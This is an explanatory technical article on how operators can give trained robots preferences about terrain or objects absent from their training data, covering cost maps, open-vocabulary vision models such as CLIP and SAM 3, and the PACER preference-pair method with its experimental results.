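# Specifying preferences at deployment time over categories unseen in training

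## The problem and the parts of a system that addresses it

Robots and software agents learn from a limited set of examples. The operator, the person or organization that deploys the system and decides how it should behave, often cares about something missing from those examples. Specifying a preference at deployment time means telling a trained system how to treat such a thing (avoid it, favor it, handle it gently) without retraining it. An unseen category is a kind of object, terrain or situation missing from the data used to train the system's task-specific parts. Much of the controlled evidence comes from robots that drive outdoors, because it is easy to measure whether they crossed ground they were supposed to avoid.

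Suppose a campus delivery robot has trained on images of pavement, grass and gravel. Its shortest route crosses a bed of mulch, which none of those images contained, and the operator wants it to stay off mulch.

Most outdoor robots choose their routes with a cost map. *Environmental Representation*, a page in the manual of the widely used open-source navigation package Nav2, defines it as a regular two-dimensional grid whose cells each hold a cost. A search algorithm called a planner then looks for the route across the grid with the lowest total cost. To keep the robot off mulch, the system has to assign high costs to the cells that contain it. Nav2 lets an operator draw keep-out zones on a map, which solves the problem if the operator knows where every bed of mulch is. A preference about mulch in general also has to apply to beds that nobody has marked on the map.

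Some systems use a policy rather than a cost map. A policy is a function from what the system observes to what it does next, such as from camera images to steering commands. *PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) predicts costs instead because existing planners readily accept them. The operator can also inspect a cost map when the robot misbehaves.

### Two older designs

The simplest way to fill in the map is a classifier with a cost table. *GA-Nav* (Guan, Kothandaraman and colleagues, 2021) is a clear example. Its network assigns every pixel of a camera image to one of six groups: smooth ground (concrete, asphalt), rough (gravel, grass, dirt, sand), bumpy (rocks), forbidden (water, bushes), obstacles, and background. The software projects the result onto the ground in front of the robot and looks up a cost for each group, starting at zero for smooth ground and rising through rough,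 bumpy, forbidden and obstacle. It adds these costs to a second map computed from the height of the terrain, and the planner uses the total to choose a route. An operator who changes their mind about rough ground edits one number, and the planner uses the new value for the next route.

The problem is that the classifier can only assign categories from its label set, the fixed list it learned to tell apart. *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (Jiang, Osteen et al., 2020) introduced one of the standard collections of labeled off-road images. Its 20 classes include mud, rubble, puddle, log and fence, but not mulch. A classifier with this list spreads all its probability over the listed classes, so it might label a patch of mulch as dirt or grass and give it that class's cost. The operator can't set a cost for mulch because the table has no row for it. Raising the cost of dirt would keep the robot off mulch,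 but also off every dirt path.

Even when a category has a row, the network may fail to recognize it. Sky, grass, trees and bushes make up 94% of the labeled pixels in the RELLIS-3D images. Jiang and colleagues scored two strong networks of the time by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. Both networks scored above 84 on grass, but they scored 0 and 2.9 on logs and less than 1 on open water. A robot told to avoid water could not have relied on either network to find it.

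Fixed groups are still commonly used for evaluation. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026), for example, reports its results on the same six groups. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (2026) uses a more flexible version of the table, in which written prompts replace the fixed labels and each robot has a score for how well each prompted terrain suits it. Someone can add "mulch" to the prompts, but the method divides each pixel's probability among the listed prompts, so a terrain missing from the list is still assigned to the wrong prompt.

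The other older design does not use labels. It trains a network to turn each small patch of ground into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar ground. A second, much smaller network turns the embedding into a cost. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) describes one such system, STERLING, which learns its embedding from data collected as the robot drives. Training pushes two views of the same spot toward similar numbers, and pushes those numbers to agree with what the robot's joints, feet and motion sensors registered there. The software then sorts the patches into clusters, the operator ranks the clusters from best to worst, and the small network learns costs that fit the ranking.

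Since the embedding is continuous, mulch gets a position in it even if no one has named mulch. If the operator wants a different ranking, the embedding stays the same, but the small network has to be retrained. In Karnan's work, a companion system called PATERN had learned from concrete, grass and marble rocks, and then had to follow a three-mile trail in Austin while preferring dirt, gravel and concrete to bushes, mulch and rocks. It needed about five minutes of extra data on dirt, bush and mulch, plus retraining, before it could attempt the trail, which it finished with one intervention. PATERN collects such data by driving over the terrain, so the robot had to drive on mulch to learn to avoid it.

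Embeddings also cover new appearances less well in practice than in principle. When Mao and colleagues used STERLING to plan routes on aerial maps of familiar places, about 7% of the path crossed the terrain the operator liked least. On maps of unfamiliar places, the share was 27%. An embedding can handle new terrain only if it places similar patches near each other, and nothing in the training guarantees that.

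### The operator's hidden costs

Both designs address the same problem, which Mao and colleagues state formally. Let *H* be a function that gives every terrain *τ* a cost *H*(*τ*) of zero or more that is higher the more the operator minds the robot being there. A route is a series of positions, and its true cost is the sum of *H* over the terrain at each position. The operator wants the route with the lowest true cost.

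The robot has no direct access to *H*, which is in the operator's head, or to the terrains, which it sees only in images. So the system needs a function *R* that takes an image and some stand-in for *H* (a table, a ranking, a few example pictures, a sentence) and returns a cost map. The map is good if its lowest-cost route is also one of the lowest-cost routes under *H*. Its numbers don't have to equal the operator's own, which few operators could state.

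*H* cannot be learned once and shipped with the robot. Schwaiger, Seyser and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Language Priors to Field Adaptation* that how passable a surface is depends on the terrain, the machine and the mission together, so no single label can be right for every robot or task. Mulch may be harmless to a legged robot but a nuisance to one with small wheels, and an operator who usually avoids mulch may accept it when a parcel is urgent.

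The formulation assumes that appearance reveals enough about the terrain and that a terrain has the same cost wherever it occurs. Karnan gives a counterexample to the first assumption: fallen leaves can make a sidewalk, a lawn and a forest trail look alike, even though the ground beneath them behaves quite differently. The second assumption fails for the instruction "prefer grass unless it borders a building", an example from *OVERSEEC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026), whose system turns written instructions into cost maps. A table with a single cost for grass cannot represent that rule. Treating "grass beside a building" as a separate terrain would solve this, but the list of terrains would then grow with every condition an operator might think of.

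### Why order is not enough

People find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to put a number on either, so many methods collect only an ordering. Mao and colleagues prove that a correct ordering is necessary. If the operator prefers pavement to mulch, a map must penalize pavement less than mulch to reliably yield the operator's preferred routes. A small calculation shows why a correct ordering isn't sufficient.

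Suppose a robot can reach a door by 30 meters of pavement or by a shortcut across 10 meters of grass. Pavement has a penalty of 0.1 per meter, so the paved route totals 3. If grass has a penalty of 0.2 per meter, the shortcut totals 2 and the robot should take it. If grass has a penalty of 0.5 per meter, the shortcut totals 5 and the robot should take the pavement. The operator prefers pavement to grass in both cases, so that ranking alone doesn't determine the route. The choice depends on whether the penalty per meter for grass is more or less than three times that for pavement, because the paved route is three times as long.

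Regret is the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one. A robot that always goes around the grass has a regret of 1 when grass costs 0.2, and one that always cuts across it has a regret of 2 when grass costs 0.5.

The planner therefore needs the ratios between costs. If terrain is the only cost, multiplying every terrain cost by ten changes no route, but adding the same amount to each can. With pavement at 0.1 and grass at 0.5, the robot takes the paved route around the grass. Add 0.2 to both and the paved route costs 9 against 7 for the grass, although the gap between the two surfaces is still 0.4. A method that recovers only the gaps between an operator's costs therefore doesn't give the planner the ratios it needs. A table that sets the cost of smooth ground to zero, as GA-Nav's does, also gives no usable ratio between smooth ground and other surfaces. If terrain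 were the only cost, the planner would choose a kilometer of asphalt over one step on grass.

Experiments in a follow-up paper, *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2025), show the effect. The paper lets the operator attach a strength to each preference and compares the result with PACER, which receives only the order. PACER often rated the best route poorly when that route crossed mildly disliked ground to save distance. Karnan concedes that recovering costs from rankings is underconstrained, though the approximation worked well enough on the robots. Schwaiger and colleagues stress an advantage of orderings. They do not depend on anyone's arbitrary numerical scale, so data from different sources can go into the same training set.

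### What the robot meets and what the operator mentioned

"Unseen" can describe the robot's surroundings or the things the operator's preference is about. Mao and colleagues tested the combinations separately with PACER, which receives the preference as a few pairs of small images, with the preferred terrain marked in each pair. The pairs either did or did not show the terrain the robot would meet. The familiar surroundings were three campus locations, and the unfamiliar ones were aerial maps from around the world. For each planned path, the researchers measured how much lay on terrain that the operator's hidden ordering put in a low, medium or high cost tier.

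| Surroundings | Does the preference show the ground that is there? | Path on low-cost ground | Path on high-cost ground | High-cost share of the ideal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Yes | 74% | 6% | 3% |
| Familiar | No | 68% | 16% | 3% |
| Unfamiliar | Yes | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar | No | 54% | 44% | 2% |

The familiar and unfamiliar maps differ in difficulty, so results are best compared within each pair of rows. On familiar terrain, giving the system an irrelevant preference makes the result about ten percentage points worse. The system then relies on its learned prior, which is the set of costs it assumes when the operator's input does not determine them. This works tolerably because its training included sensible costs for those surfaces. On unfamiliar terrain, an irrelevant preference makes the result 34 points worse, and nearly half the path crosses terrain the operator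 wanted to avoid.

In the third row, the delivery robot's operator shows it mulch and marks pavement as better. In the fourth, the operator compares pavement with grass without mentioning mulch, then sends the robot somewhere it will encounter mulch. The third case is encouraging, but the fourth is probably more common because operators can't list everything a robot will encounter. A system can do well in one case and fail badly in the other.

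### Where a failure can lie

When the robot drives over the mulch anyway, the cause may lie in any of several places, and the repairs have little in common.

The robot may not have recognized the mulch. If the classifier labeled it as dirt, or the embedding placed it among patches of bare soil, no instruction about mulch could have affected the cells containing it. Recognition can also fail for familiar categories. In Mao and colleagues' tests of a real robot on campus ground that included mulch, a classifier with a cost table succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and PACER succeeded in 19. They suspect that difficult lighting and variation in the terrain's appearance caused the classifier's failures at two of the four sites.

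The system may instead have separated mulch from everything else but misread the preference. It may rank the terrains correctly but get the size of the preference wrong, as with the grass shortcut. It may also have attached the preference to the wrong property. An operator who marks dry pavement as better than dark, wet mulch might get a robot that avoids dark ground, including wet pavement.

The remaining possibility is that the system received the preference correctly, but the preference did not determine what the robot did. A planner normally adds terrain cost to other terms, such as the cost of obstacles and of crowding pedestrians, each with its own weight. If the weight on terrain is small, the robot may cross mulch even when the mulch has the correct terrain cost, because a detour would add more to the other terms than it would save on terrain. Trained policies can fail in a similar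 way, called misgeneralization, in which the policy behaves competently in a new situation but toward something other than what the operator meant.

These causes can be hard to tell apart from the robot's path alone. STERLING planned about as well as PACER on familiar aerial maps but succeeded in only 6 of the 20 real trials, often because the robot strayed slightly onto ground it should have avoided. Mao and colleagues trace this to STERLING's terrain costs, though it looks like poor driving. STERLING assigns costs to whole patches, so a patch that is half sidewalk and half grass gets a blend of the two costs, which blurs the edge the robot should respect.

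A cost map makes the diagnosis easier. The operator can reverse the preference about mulch and see how the costs of the mulch cells change. If they don't change, the system has probably not connected the preference with that ground. If they change by the wrong amount, or the costs of other cells change too, it has misinterpreted the preference. If the costs are right but the robot still drives over mulch it should avoid, the fault is in the planner, its weights or the steering. A policy that goes straight from images to motion has no such map, so its operator has to infer all of this from what the robot does.

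## Recognizing things that were not in the training labels

A system has to recognize mulch before it can apply a preference about mulch. An open-vocabulary model looks for whatever a text prompt names, so an operator can add mulch by typing the word, without collecting labeled pictures of it.

### Matching images with text

Many open-vocabulary models build on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks called encoders, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that turns text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that each image's embedding would be close to its caption's. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

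Each training step takes a batch of *N* images with their captions and computes the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between every image *i* and every caption *j*. It then adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss:

*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/*T*) ) + log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/*T*) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability of picking the right caption for image *i* from the whole batch, and the second contains the probability of picking the right image for caption *i*. The temperature *T* sets how much a small difference in similarity matters, and in CLIP it ended up at about 0.01. This training is called contrastive because the loss depends only on how much better the true pair matches than the other pairs in the batch, not on how high its similarity is.

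CLIP describes a whole image, but a planner must distinguish mulch from the rest of the ground. CLIPSeg, which Timo Lüddecke and Alexander Ecker published in 2022, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a small network that scores every pixel against the prompt. The software then marks the pixels that score above a threshold. Rana and colleagues, who use CLIPSeg on satellite images, note that thin features get lower scores than broad areas. A high threshold breaks thin features into fragments, and a low one adds noise to the broad areas. The researchers chose thresholds of 0.4 for thin features and 0.8 for broad areas, and use a language model to sort each new name into one of the two groups.

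### Forced choice

Suppose the delivery robot's list contains "dirt", "gravel" and "grass", and the camera sees mulch. The cosine similarities with the three names are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.22. CLIP's usual procedure divides them by the temperature, giving 28, 26 and 22, then exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum. The resulting probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. This looks like a confident identification of dirt, although none of the names is right.

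The calculation uses only the differences between the cosines. Values of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.12 would give the same probabilities, even though every name fits the image less well. If the operator adds "mulch" and its cosine is 0.31, "mulch" gets a probability of about 95% and the problem is solved, but the operator has to know that the name was missing.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues measured how well a confidence cutoff can catch such errors. They showed six models 50,000 photographs twice, once with all 1,000 category names and once without the name of the thing in the picture, so that every answer in the second run was wrong. They pooled these errors with the correct answers from the first run. With a cutoff that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were right, depending on the model.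 CLIP scored lowest, at 46%, compared with 38% if every answer had been accepted. A cutoff strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers right kept at most 11% of the correct ones.

A cutoff on the raw cosine did worse than a cutoff on the probabilities, even though the raw cosine doesn't depend on the other names. One likely reason is that some images have high similarity to almost any text. Listing every conceivable name doesn't solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues found that longer lists made the models worse at the original task.

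### A separate score for each concept

The alternative is to ask a yes-or-no question about each concept. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the model's raw score *x* for one name into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other names, so all the answers can be "no". This format isn't enough by itself. Google's SigLIP uses a sigmoid, but it was no better than the other models at rejecting wrong names in Miller and colleagues' test.

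Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, trained a model specifically to make this decision. The first two versions of Meta's Segment Anything Model mainly outlined whatever the user clicked on. SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase and outlines everything in the image that matches it. One part of the network estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image, and another scores each candidate object assuming it does. SAM 3 multiplies the two and keeps candidates whose product is at least 0.5. If a candidate scores 0.9 but the probability that the concept is present is 0.1, the product is 0.09 and SAM 3 returns nothing.

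Much of the improvement seems to come from the training data, to which Carion and colleagues added "hard negatives", plausible names for things that are not in the picture. They scored yes-or-no decisions about whether the named thing was in the picture, using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Increasing the hard negatives from 0 to 30 per image raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68 but hardly changed the accuracy of the outlines. In separate runs, adding the presence score to the network raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82.

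On their main benchmark, which combines presence decisions with outline quality, SAM 3 scores 54 out of 100, compared with 25 for the best earlier model and 73 for human annotators. On LVIS, an older benchmark of mostly everyday objects, SAM 3's average precision for outlines is 48.5, compared with a previous best of 38.5. Meta's later version, *SAM 3.1*, adds a shared memory for handling many objects together.

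Robots can also use the presence score to search their stored images. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) compares ways of finding an object in these images. Taking the image with the highest cosine similarity always produces an answer, even if the object was never there. Checking the best few images with SAM 3 lets the system report that the object is absent. A language model given captions of the images can also reject a request, but it may guess that there is dish soap because a caption mentions a sink and a bottle of cleaner.

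### Showing an example instead of a name

An operator can supply a picture of something that has no common name, such as a warehouse's own type of crate, or something that has a name but looks unusual, such as mulch dyed bright red. The simplest method embeds the picture with the image encoder and looks for patches of new images with similar embeddings. A threshold tuned for words may not work for pictures, because similarities between two images can fall in a different range from similarities between an image and a text. Schwaiger and colleagues had to correct for a mismatch of this kind when they moved a terrain estimator from text to image patches.

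SAM 3 lets a user draw a box around an example and mark it as something to include or exclude. Carion and colleagues tested it with a single box on images known to contain the object. Average precision rose from 58.8 with the name to 76.8 with the box on the COCO benchmark, and from 54.7 to 76.0 on LVIS. These gains overstate what an operator should expect, because the box came from the correct answers for the same image. The model already had one of the answers, and the other objects it had to find were in the same light and often of the same make. An operator who photographs mulch wants the robot to recognize it on another day in another place.

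An example also does not specify which of its properties matter, such as the color or wetness of the mulch. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that text conveys an abstract concept better than an example does. SAM 3 can take both at once, but its behavior is undefined if they conflict, such as when the text is "fish" and the box contains only a tail.

### Negation

An operator might ask for "grass without puddles", but CLIP-style models handle such requests very badly. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the correct caption for an image from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named something in the picture, but 3% of the time when it said that something was missing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. CLIP often chose a caption that said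 an object was missing when it was in the picture, because "no dog" has nearly the same embedding as "dog" and so matches a picture of a dog. Versions of CLIP up to seven times larger did no better.

The training captions are part of the cause. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that negation is rare in the captions used to train CLIP, and that captions containing it often don't fit their images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that better captions would not be enough. In their simplified model, an image has an activation *α* for each concept, which is positive if the concept is present and zero otherwise. The text has a coefficient *β* for each concept, and the similarity is the sum of the products *αβ*. Take two pictures of the same lawn, one dry and one with a puddle. Their scores differ as follows:

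score(dry) − score(wet) = −*α*(puddle) × *β*(puddle)

The dry lawn ranks higher only if the coefficient for "puddle" is negative. But images that match the caption "grass without puddles" contain no puddles, so their activation is zero, and pulling the caption toward them can at best bring the coefficient to zero. Mismatched images in the batch do put some negative pressure on the coefficient, but Kim and colleagues argue that this mostly teaches the encoder a general response to words like "without". Real embeddings don't separate concepts this neatly, so the proof is better read as an explanation of the tendency than as a hard limit.

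Researchers have tried three fixes. Alhamoud and colleagues retrained CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on four-way questions about COCO photographs from 24% to 54%, but on ordinary searches without negation, it lowered the share that found the right image among the top five from 65% to 55%. A second approach removes the unwanted concept from the text embedding, so the search ignores the concept but doesn't penalize images that contain it. Kim and colleagues' own method goes further by looking for the concept in each image and lowering the image's score if it seems to be there. On galleries where only some images contained the unwanted object, the ranking score was 63 for plain CLIP, 73 after removing the concept from the text and 83 with the subtraction. Their method still sometimes penalizes an image for an object that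 isn't in it.

For a cost map, the equivalent is to ask for "grass" and "puddle" separately and subtract the puddle region from the grass region. Rana and colleagues' system has a built-in operation for this. SAM 3 requires separate requests anyway, because it accepts only simple noun phrases. The result depends on the puddle detector, and any puddle it misses stays in the grass region.

### Absent things that resemble the name

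A presence score should be low for a name that doesn't apply, but a close resemblance can raise it. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited photographs so that an object took on a feature of something else, then prompted models with the misleading name. The test has 2,146 edited images, and people checked every edit. The percentages show how often each system wrongly accepted the name.

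| What the edit changed | Example of a misleading name | SAM 3 | SAM 3 with a checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern | "giraffe" for a suitcase with giraffe markings | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Surroundings | "polar bear" for a teddy bear in snow | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Material | "real airplane" for a cloud in the shape of one | 66.3% | 29.2% |

The material results matter to an operator who wants a robot to stay off grass but allows it on artificial turf. The wording of the prompts may partly explain these results. A model that matches the noun and ignores the adjective will fail on a prompt such as "real airplane", and a person asked for the airplane might also point to the cloud. In the last column, GPT-5.5 checks the outlines that SAM 3 produces. This check more than halved the errors about material, but errors about surroundings increased. Across all three kinds of edit, SAM 3 alone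 accepted 21.2% of the misleading names. OpenSeeD, another open-vocabulary model, accepted 14.9% but was much worse at outlining objects when given the right name. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a text-driven detector with an earlier Segment Anything Model, accepted 94.5%.

### Present things that the model rejects

The opposite error, missing something that is present, can be more dangerous for a robot that has to avoid that thing. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) tested SAM 3 on images that contained what the prompt named. On one set of pictures of transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted "glass" on 93% of the images and "see-through object" on 1%. But a different output of the same network, a map that scores each pixel before the presence score is applied, found the glass almost equally well with both phrases. Its overlap with the true region was 0.88 for "glass" and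 0.84 for "see-through object", where 1 is perfect. With "see-through object", SAM 3 had located the glass but then discarded the result. SAM 3.1 accepted and rejected prompts in nearly the same pattern.

Ordinary nouns worked much better as prompts than descriptions did. In pictures of camouflaged animals, SAM 3 accepted the animal's name on 67% of images and "camouflaged animal" on 6%. Preferences often concern properties, such as whether a surface is slippery or an object is fragile, so operators are likely to write descriptions. If the planner then receives an empty mask, it could mean either that there was no slippery ground or that the model rejected the phrase.

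Forcing the presence score to 1 recovers most of the lost regions, but the model can then no longer indicate that a concept is absent. Wu and colleagues instead trained a modified copy of the network, with a new presence score that learned from images verified not to contain the concept. It averaged 90.5 over seven tasks, against 82.6 for the next best model that takes text prompts. They trained it on those same seven tasks, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle a property that nobody thought to include. A simpler precaution is for an operator to try several wordings on photographs known to show the thing.

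### Specialist terms and unfamiliar scenes

Performance falls sharply when the labels come from a specialized field. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on two collections of datasets, using the original labels as prompts. Its average precision was 61.0 on ODinW13, a general collection, and 15.2 on RF100-VL, where many labels are technical. A small version of Grounding DINO, an older detector, scored 15.7 on RF100-VL. Training on ten examples raised SAM 3's score there to 36.5, but the operator hoped to avoid retraining. The labels for such training needn't come from people. In one experiment, the researchers left food and drink out of SAM 3's training, then added labels for them that SAM 3 produced and other models checked. These labels eventually worked about as well as human ones.

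Outdoor robots also see scenes unlike typical web photographs, with rough ground filling most of the frame. Schwaiger and colleagues tested models against a dataset of human judgments about which of two points on off-road ground was easier to cross, or whether they were equal. An open-vocabulary model given the single fixed prompt "tarmac" disagreed with people on 24% to 35% of the pairs, depending on how far apart two scores had to be to count as different. A network trained on this dataset disagreed on 12.5% to 22.5%.

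The comparison makes the text-based model look worse at recognition than it probably is. People had marked about 65% of the test pairs as equal, so a model that called every pair equal would be wrong 35% of the time. At the two stricter settings, the fixed prompt was wrong on 34% and 35% of pairs, which suggests that its scores were too close together to count as different. At the most lenient setting it was wrong on 24%, compared with 16.5% for the trained network. When Schwaiger and colleagues kept the same image encoder and trained only about 8,200 parameters on top of it, the error fell to 17%. The encoder had separated the surfaces reasonably well, and much of the loss came from using one word to interpret its output.

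### "Unseen" depends on which training data is meant

Researchers call a result zero-shot when the model was not trained on labeled examples from the test's own dataset, though it may have learned the same categories elsewhere. SAM 3's training included four million different phrases, which probably cover most of the everyday objects in LVIS. Its zero-shot score on LVIS therefore shows that it can handle a new set of images and labeling rules, but is only weak evidence of how well it recognizes objects that are new to it.

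Later training stages also affect how well a model recognizes unseen categories. Developers often take an encoder trained on the web and train a smaller network on top of it to outline a limited list of categories. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) reports that, with the images held fixed, adding or removing a closely related name on this list changed an unlisted category's overlap score by 21 points out of 100. Swapping unrelated names made no difference. The encoder still distinguished the categories that did worse, but training had raised the scores of the listed names so much that the model assigned every pixel to one of them. If this explanation is right, mulch should do better when the list includes "wood chips" than when it includes only roads and buildings, even though mulch is unseen in both cases.

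Miller and colleagues go further and redefine an unknown category as one missing from the names supplied at deployment, since web-scale training has covered most things an operator could think of. This definition suits the delivery robot well. Garden shops publish captioned pictures of mulch, so typing the word probably matches something the encoder has already learned. Success with mulch gives much less reason to expect the method to work on a component the operator's company invented last month. Testing that would require a category that appeared after the training data was collected, or a search of the data to confirm that the category is missing.

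## Preferences given as pairs of example images

An operator who wants a delivery robot to stay off mulch can photograph some mulch and some pavement and mark the pavement as better. The marked pair shows which terrains the operator means and which one they prefer, so nobody has to find a name that the vision model recognizes. Mao and colleagues designed PACER to take a set of these pairs, which they call a preference context. The operator can replace the set at any time without changing the network's weights.

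### From three pairs to a cost map

PACER's context consists of three pairs of small image patches. The software places the preferred patch in each pair above the other and stacks the pairs into a single array. A network called the preference encoder turns this array into an embedding, and a second encoder does the same for a bird's-eye view of the surroundings. A decoder network combines the two embeddings and outputs a cost between 0 and 1 for every pixel of the view, without any step that labels the terrain. If the operator swaps the patches in the pair that compares mulch with pavement, the preference embedding changes, and the decoder should now give mulch a lower cost than pavement.

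Training requires many examples of a context, a view and the cost map that should result. Mao and colleagues built them from about 950 images of the University of Texas campus in Austin, using an existing classifier to label the terrain. For each example, they took an order of the *L* terrain types from best to worst and gave the terrain in position *l* this cost:

*H*(*l*) = (*l* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

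With five terrains, the costs are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The target map gives each pixel the cost of its terrain. To make the context, the researchers drew three pairs from the order and picked a patch for each terrain from a bank of about 800. Five terrains form ten pairs, which allow 720 sequences of three, so a single order yields many contexts even with the same patches.

The formula always spaces the costs evenly, so an operator who slightly dislikes grass and detests bushes gets the same target map as one whose dislike grows by the same amount with each step down the list.

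Three pairs also leave much of the preference order unspecified. They can fully order at most four terrains, and only if each pair links to the next, as in pavement over gravel, gravel over grass, and grass over mulch. If the pairs have no terrain in common, they cover six terrains, and 90 of the 720 possible orders are consistent with them. The network has to fill the gaps with its learned prior. Mao and colleagues stopped at three pairs to limit the size of the model and dataset, and suggest a context of variable length as future work.

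### What each training phase adds

The researchers trained PACER in three phases. The first ran for 100 passes through the data and used real images with what they call realistic preferences, such as concrete over pebbles, then grass, loose marble rocks and bushes. The first author chose these preferences based on safety and manners. Loose marble is risky for a wheeled robot, while a lawn is safe for the robot but is damaged by driving on it.

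If the preference order rarely changes, a network can do well by memorizing how each terrain usually ranks and largely ignoring the context. The second phase, which lasted five passes, therefore added examples with the same images but randomly shuffled orders. A lawn could then be the best terrain in one example and the worst in the next, so the correct ranking depended on the context.

The third phase, again of 100 passes, trained the network on unfamiliar terrain. Software covered some of the terrains in the images with 14 synthetic textures from an open library, and the researchers shuffled the order again. The patches in the context showed the same textures. Since a texture had no usual cost, the network had to find the part of the view that resembled a patch and set its cost accordingly. Each later phase also used the data from earlier phases.

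To see what each phase contributed, Mao and colleagues planned routes on aerial maps with the network as it stood after each one. They used realistic preferences and inverted ones, with every pair reversed. The table shows how much of the path lay on the ground the operator liked least.

| Network trained through | Familiar places, realistic | Familiar places, inverted | Unfamiliar places, realistic | Unfamiliar places, inverted |
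|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (realistic preferences) | 2.32% | 60.48% | 32.18% | 62.10% |
| Phase 2 (shuffled preferences) | 10.55% | 8.23% | 28.40% | 46.17% |
| Phase 3 (synthetic terrains) | 4.91% | 8.46% | 9.34% | 12.25% |

The first row shows a learned prior overriding the operator's preference. In unfamiliar places, the phase 1 network put 60.78% of the path on the best-ranked ground under a realistic preference and 62.10% on the worst-ranked ground under an inverted one. Inversion turns the best-ranked ground into the worst-ranked, so a robot that took the same routes whatever the operator's preference would produce roughly these figures.

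On familiar ground with a realistic preference, the phase 1 network is the best of the three and appears to follow instructions almost perfectly, but only because they match what it would have done anyway. An operator might not notice that it isn't using them. Testing only sensible preferences can't reveal whether a system uses them, so it helps to invert one.

Shuffled orders largely fixed the problem in familiar places, where the high-cost share under inverted preferences fell from 60.48% to 8.23%. In unfamiliar places, the share was still 46.17%. By then the network had learned to use the context, but it often failed to match a patch of unfamiliar ground with the same ground in the view. The synthetic textures reduced this share to 12.25%. Some of that reduction may come from the extra training, since the third phase was 20 times as long as the second.

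Greater flexibility reduced performance with realistic preferences in familiar places, where the share of the path on the best ground fell from 95.97% after phase 1 to 76.66% after phase 3. An operator whose preferences never change and whose robot never leaves campus would be better off with the phase 1 network.

### When the pairs leave out the ground ahead

PACER's training loss also affects how it treats terrain that appears in none of the pairs. The loss is the cross-entropy between predicted and target costs, averaged over the pixels. When one input could have several different targets, the network minimizes this loss by predicting their average.

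The third phase drew equally from realistic, shuffled and synthetic examples. Concrete costs 0 in the realistic order above and 0.5 on average when the order is random, so if the pairs gave no hint about concrete, the best prediction would be (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.33. Bushes cost 1 in the realistic order, so the best prediction for them would be about 0.67. Concrete would still have the lower predicted cost, but by less than in the realistic order. A synthetic texture has only ever had random costs, so the best prediction for it is 0.5, and two synthetic textures missing from the pairs would get the same cost. Real networks don't learn averages this cleanly, but the calculation suggests why the prior helps somewhat on familiar terrain and very little on new terrain.

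This fits the earlier results for what Mao and colleagues call an uninformative context, which shows none of the terrains the robot will meet. Such a context did modest harm in familiar places, but in unfamiliar ones it raised the share of the path on high-cost terrain from 10.15% to 43.97%.

Part of the 43.97% may be unavoidable. The tests included both realistic and inverted preferences, and example pairs that leave out the relevant terrain can't show which of the two the operator holds, so no method could satisfy both on the same map. But the cost map looks just as definite when the pairs are irrelevant, so the operator gets no warning.

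STERLING, the embedding method described earlier, put 26.86% of its path on high-cost ground in unfamiliar places. That is worse than PACER with a relevant context and better than PACER with an irrelevant one. (STERLING's reported shares for the three cost tiers add up to 98.37%, so its figure could be off by a point or two, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

How operators give STERLING their preferences may explain some of the gap. In the original design (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the operator can rank only clusters of patches from the training data. If the training drives never crossed mulch, the operator has no mulch cluster to rank, and the traversal cost of mulch depends on which familiar terrain the embedding places it near. With PACER, the operator can give the system an image of mulch directly.

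### Trials on a real robot

The simulated routes leave out steering errors, slopes and errors in the robot's estimate of its position, so the real trials described earlier are a useful check. Mao and colleagues ran each method five times at each of four campus sites that were not on the simulated maps. They counted a run as a success if the robot reached its goal without help and without crossing undesirable ground. PACER succeeded in 19 of its 20 runs, the classifier in 12 and STERLING in 6.

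The results varied by site. The classifier succeeded in nine of ten runs at the first two sites and three of ten at the other two. STERLING succeeded in four of five runs at the last site and two of fifteen at the other three. The five runs at each site share the same course, light and puddles, so these 20 runs are weaker evidence than one run at each of 20 sites would be.

PACER outperformed the classifier that labeled its training images. The researchers don't isolate the reason, but the labeling errors may have partly averaged out over many images, or the synthetic textures may have made the network less sensitive to changes in appearance.

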